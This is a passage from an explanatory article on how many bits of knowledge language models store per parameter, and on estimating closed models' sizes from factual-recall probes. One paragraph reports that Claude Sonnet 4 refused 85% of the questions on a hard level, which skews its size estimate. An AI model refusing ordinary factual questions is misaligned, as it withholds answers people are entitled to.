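| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The overall figure lies between 2.04 and 2.19 for all six datasets with at least 1,560 facts. This is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result, despite the very different task and 40 times as many exposures.

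According to the formula, the minimum width grows like the logarithm of N. The number of bits in each fact grows at the same rate, because a larger dataset has more possible answers. The table has one row per three facts, so its size and the total information both grow like N log N, which is why the ratio is so stable. If the formula held for ever larger datasets, the ratio would slowly approach 3/(2.756 × ln 2), or about 1.6 bits per parameter.

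As layers are added, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At a width of 8, the model with one layer has about 2,860 parameters and stores about 5,790 bits, or 2.0 bits per parameter. The model with 16 layers has about 26,900 parameters and stores about 51,700 bits, or 1.9 bits per parameter. Models of intermediate depth store up to 2.4 bits per parameter. Capacity grows more slowly than the number of layers partly because the embedding table, which holds much of the information, does not grow with depth unless the dataset does.

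Basareh and colleagues also varied the size of the table directly. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but replaced 9,216 entities with one relation by 96 entities with 96 relations, which cut the number of table rows 48-fold. The minimum width rose from 6 to 45 because the rest of the model had to grow to make up for the missing rows. Counting every parameter, the first model stores about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8.

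Careful tuning therefore makes models much narrower, but these experiments do not show that they store far more information per parameter. Basareh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the logarithmic law holds when the vocabulary size is fixed, as it is in an ordinary language model.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | Material | Exposures | Parameters counted | Bits per parameter |
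|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 1,000 | All | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 100 | All | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | Random sequences | 256 or more | All | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit | Random sequences | 256 or more | All | 3.83 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, one token per entity | Up to 40,000 | All | 2.04 to 2.19 |
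| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, one token per entity | Up to 40,000 | Without the embedding table | Up to 151.6 |

The first two rows differ because of the number of exposures, and the last two differ because of the choice of parameters. Neither factor explains why Morris and colleagues measured more than 3.5 bits while Basareh and colleagues found about 2 after very long training.

The type of material probably accounts for part of that gap. In a random sequence, every token counts towards the total. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences, but Allen-Zhu and Li don't count that information. *Linger and Lose* compared two scoring methods on the same models. On 16-bit models, a method like that of Morris and colleagues gave results 1.55 to 2.13 times as high as a count of six scored attributes per person. The Morris-style method gave 3.0 to 3.3 bits per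 parameter for the models with 10 and 25 million parameters, and 2.5 to 2.7 for those with 50 million.

The two methods differ because a model can learn more about a person's biography than the six attributes. The first method compares people in the training data with unseen people from the same source, so general knowledge of the templates cancels out and only information specific to individuals remains. *Linger and Lose* does not determine which method better captures factual knowledge. Still, a factor of 1.55 to 2.13 is about as large as the ratio of 3.6 to 2, which is 1.8.

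#### Lower bounds on capacity

Each of these figures is a lower bound on what the architecture can hold, because it might store more with weights that training did not reach. Morris and colleagues say this about their own results. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments measured how much models stored after a particular kind of training, using one way of counting, so their claim that language models can store only 2 bits per parameter is too strong. The only firm upper limit is the number of bits used to represent each parameter, usually 16 or 32.

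The scoring rules can lower the figures further. Basareh and colleagues count a model as a failure if it gets a single fact wrong, however many others it has stored. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows a more extreme case. It trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a model that is itself left unchanged, on random 704-bit sequences and counted a sequence only after its code length fell below 704 bits.

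A model trained on real language starts well above that level because it assigns low probability to random text. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, initially needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence. Training its adapter on the largest dataset made random tokens more probable, which reduced the code length of unseen sequences to about 840 bits. No training sequence had a code length below 704 bits, so the measured storage was zero.

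On the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same dataset of 6,400 sequences gave the highest measurement, 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. A larger dataset or more than 16,000 updates might have raised it.

### Inferring the size of deployed models

Many companies do not disclose how many parameters their models have. Outsiders usually estimate this from prices and response speeds, but those also depend on hardware and on how the company runs the model. If each fact takes up a fairly constant amount of space, it should be possible to estimate a model's size from how many facts it can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses factual questions to make this estimate.

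Questions that measure stored information should have answers that a model cannot work out by reasoning. Li collected 1,400 such questions in seven levels of difficulty, from the capital of Norway to the river that the Bolshaya Khopa flows into. Many of the harder ones came from Wikidata or were about the work of little-known computer scientists. Li assigned the levels using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to level three, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not.

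A model's score is the percentage it gets right at each level, averaged over the seven levels. Li does not convert this into bits, since nobody knows how many facts a model has stored in total. Instead, the method compares the score with those of 93 open models of known size, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The best fit was

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

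with the score in percentage points. A model ten times as large therefore scores about 16 points higher. The relationship is logarithmic because larger models reach further into rare facts, and each further step down in frequency brings facts that appear in fewer documents.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, scored 82.6%. Solving for the number of parameters gives 10^((82.6 − 24.2)/15.9) ≈ 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion.

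#### Accuracy of the estimates

Li tested the method by leaving out one open model at a time and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for GPT-5.5 it runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

A five-point difference in the score changes the estimated size by a factor of about two. Nemotron-70B scored as well as a typical model with 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scored like a model with 18 billion.

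For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better (R² = 0.67) than the number active for each token (R² = 0.41). This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. But the number of active parameters varies little among these models, which lowers its R².

#### Objections to the first version

An earlier version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious problems.

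The first was in the scoring. That version subtracted points for wrong answers, which could push a model's score on a difficult level below zero. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zero. This mainly raised the scores of small models, which guess more often, and so made the fitted line flatter. A flatter line gives a larger estimated model size for any given high score.

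The second problem was that Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. Many were about a researcher who shared a name with others. One was about when Oxford University was founded, which is ambiguous because teaching there began by 1096 but the royal charter dates from 1248.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC see this as evidence that the results depend too much on the method, and do not present the new figure as a better estimate of the true size. Li agreed in a reply that the technique could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days.

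#### Remaining problems

The revised version no longer penalises wrong answers, omits 89 dubious questions and reports wide intervals. Its estimates still depend on the scoring rule. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer from zero to two points raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters and lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. Both rules fit the open models almost equally well, so the calibration cannot show which is right.

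This happens because models differ in how readily they refuse to answer. Without a penalty, a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the information. On one of the harder levels, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15%. The newer model's overall score was 21.5 points lower, so the formula would give an estimate of its size less than a twentieth of that for its predecessor. Li treats estimates for such cautious models as lower bounds.

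Letting a model reason before it answers can matter as much. Reasoning raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 17.3 points, which is equivalent to a twelvefold increase in estimated size, although the number of parameters stayed the same. Also, very few open models have more than a trillion parameters, so the estimates for the largest closed models rely on extending the line beyond most of the data.

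#### Frequency and release date

The training data also affects the score, because models learn facts that appear often. Among well-documented places and institutions, models answered 73% of questions about the name but only 47% of those about the founding or opening year. Many pages mention a famous bridge, but few say when it opened. This fits the laboratory finding that storage depends on how many times a model is trained on each fact.

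Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did not score significantly higher on tests of knowledge than older ones of the same size. Scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points per month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. This result has held up better than the size estimates. Sturb and LawrenceC reached the same conclusion on the earlier data under every variation they tried. On tests of reasoning, by contrast, newer models do much better than older ones of the same size. Li found a gain of about two points per month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.
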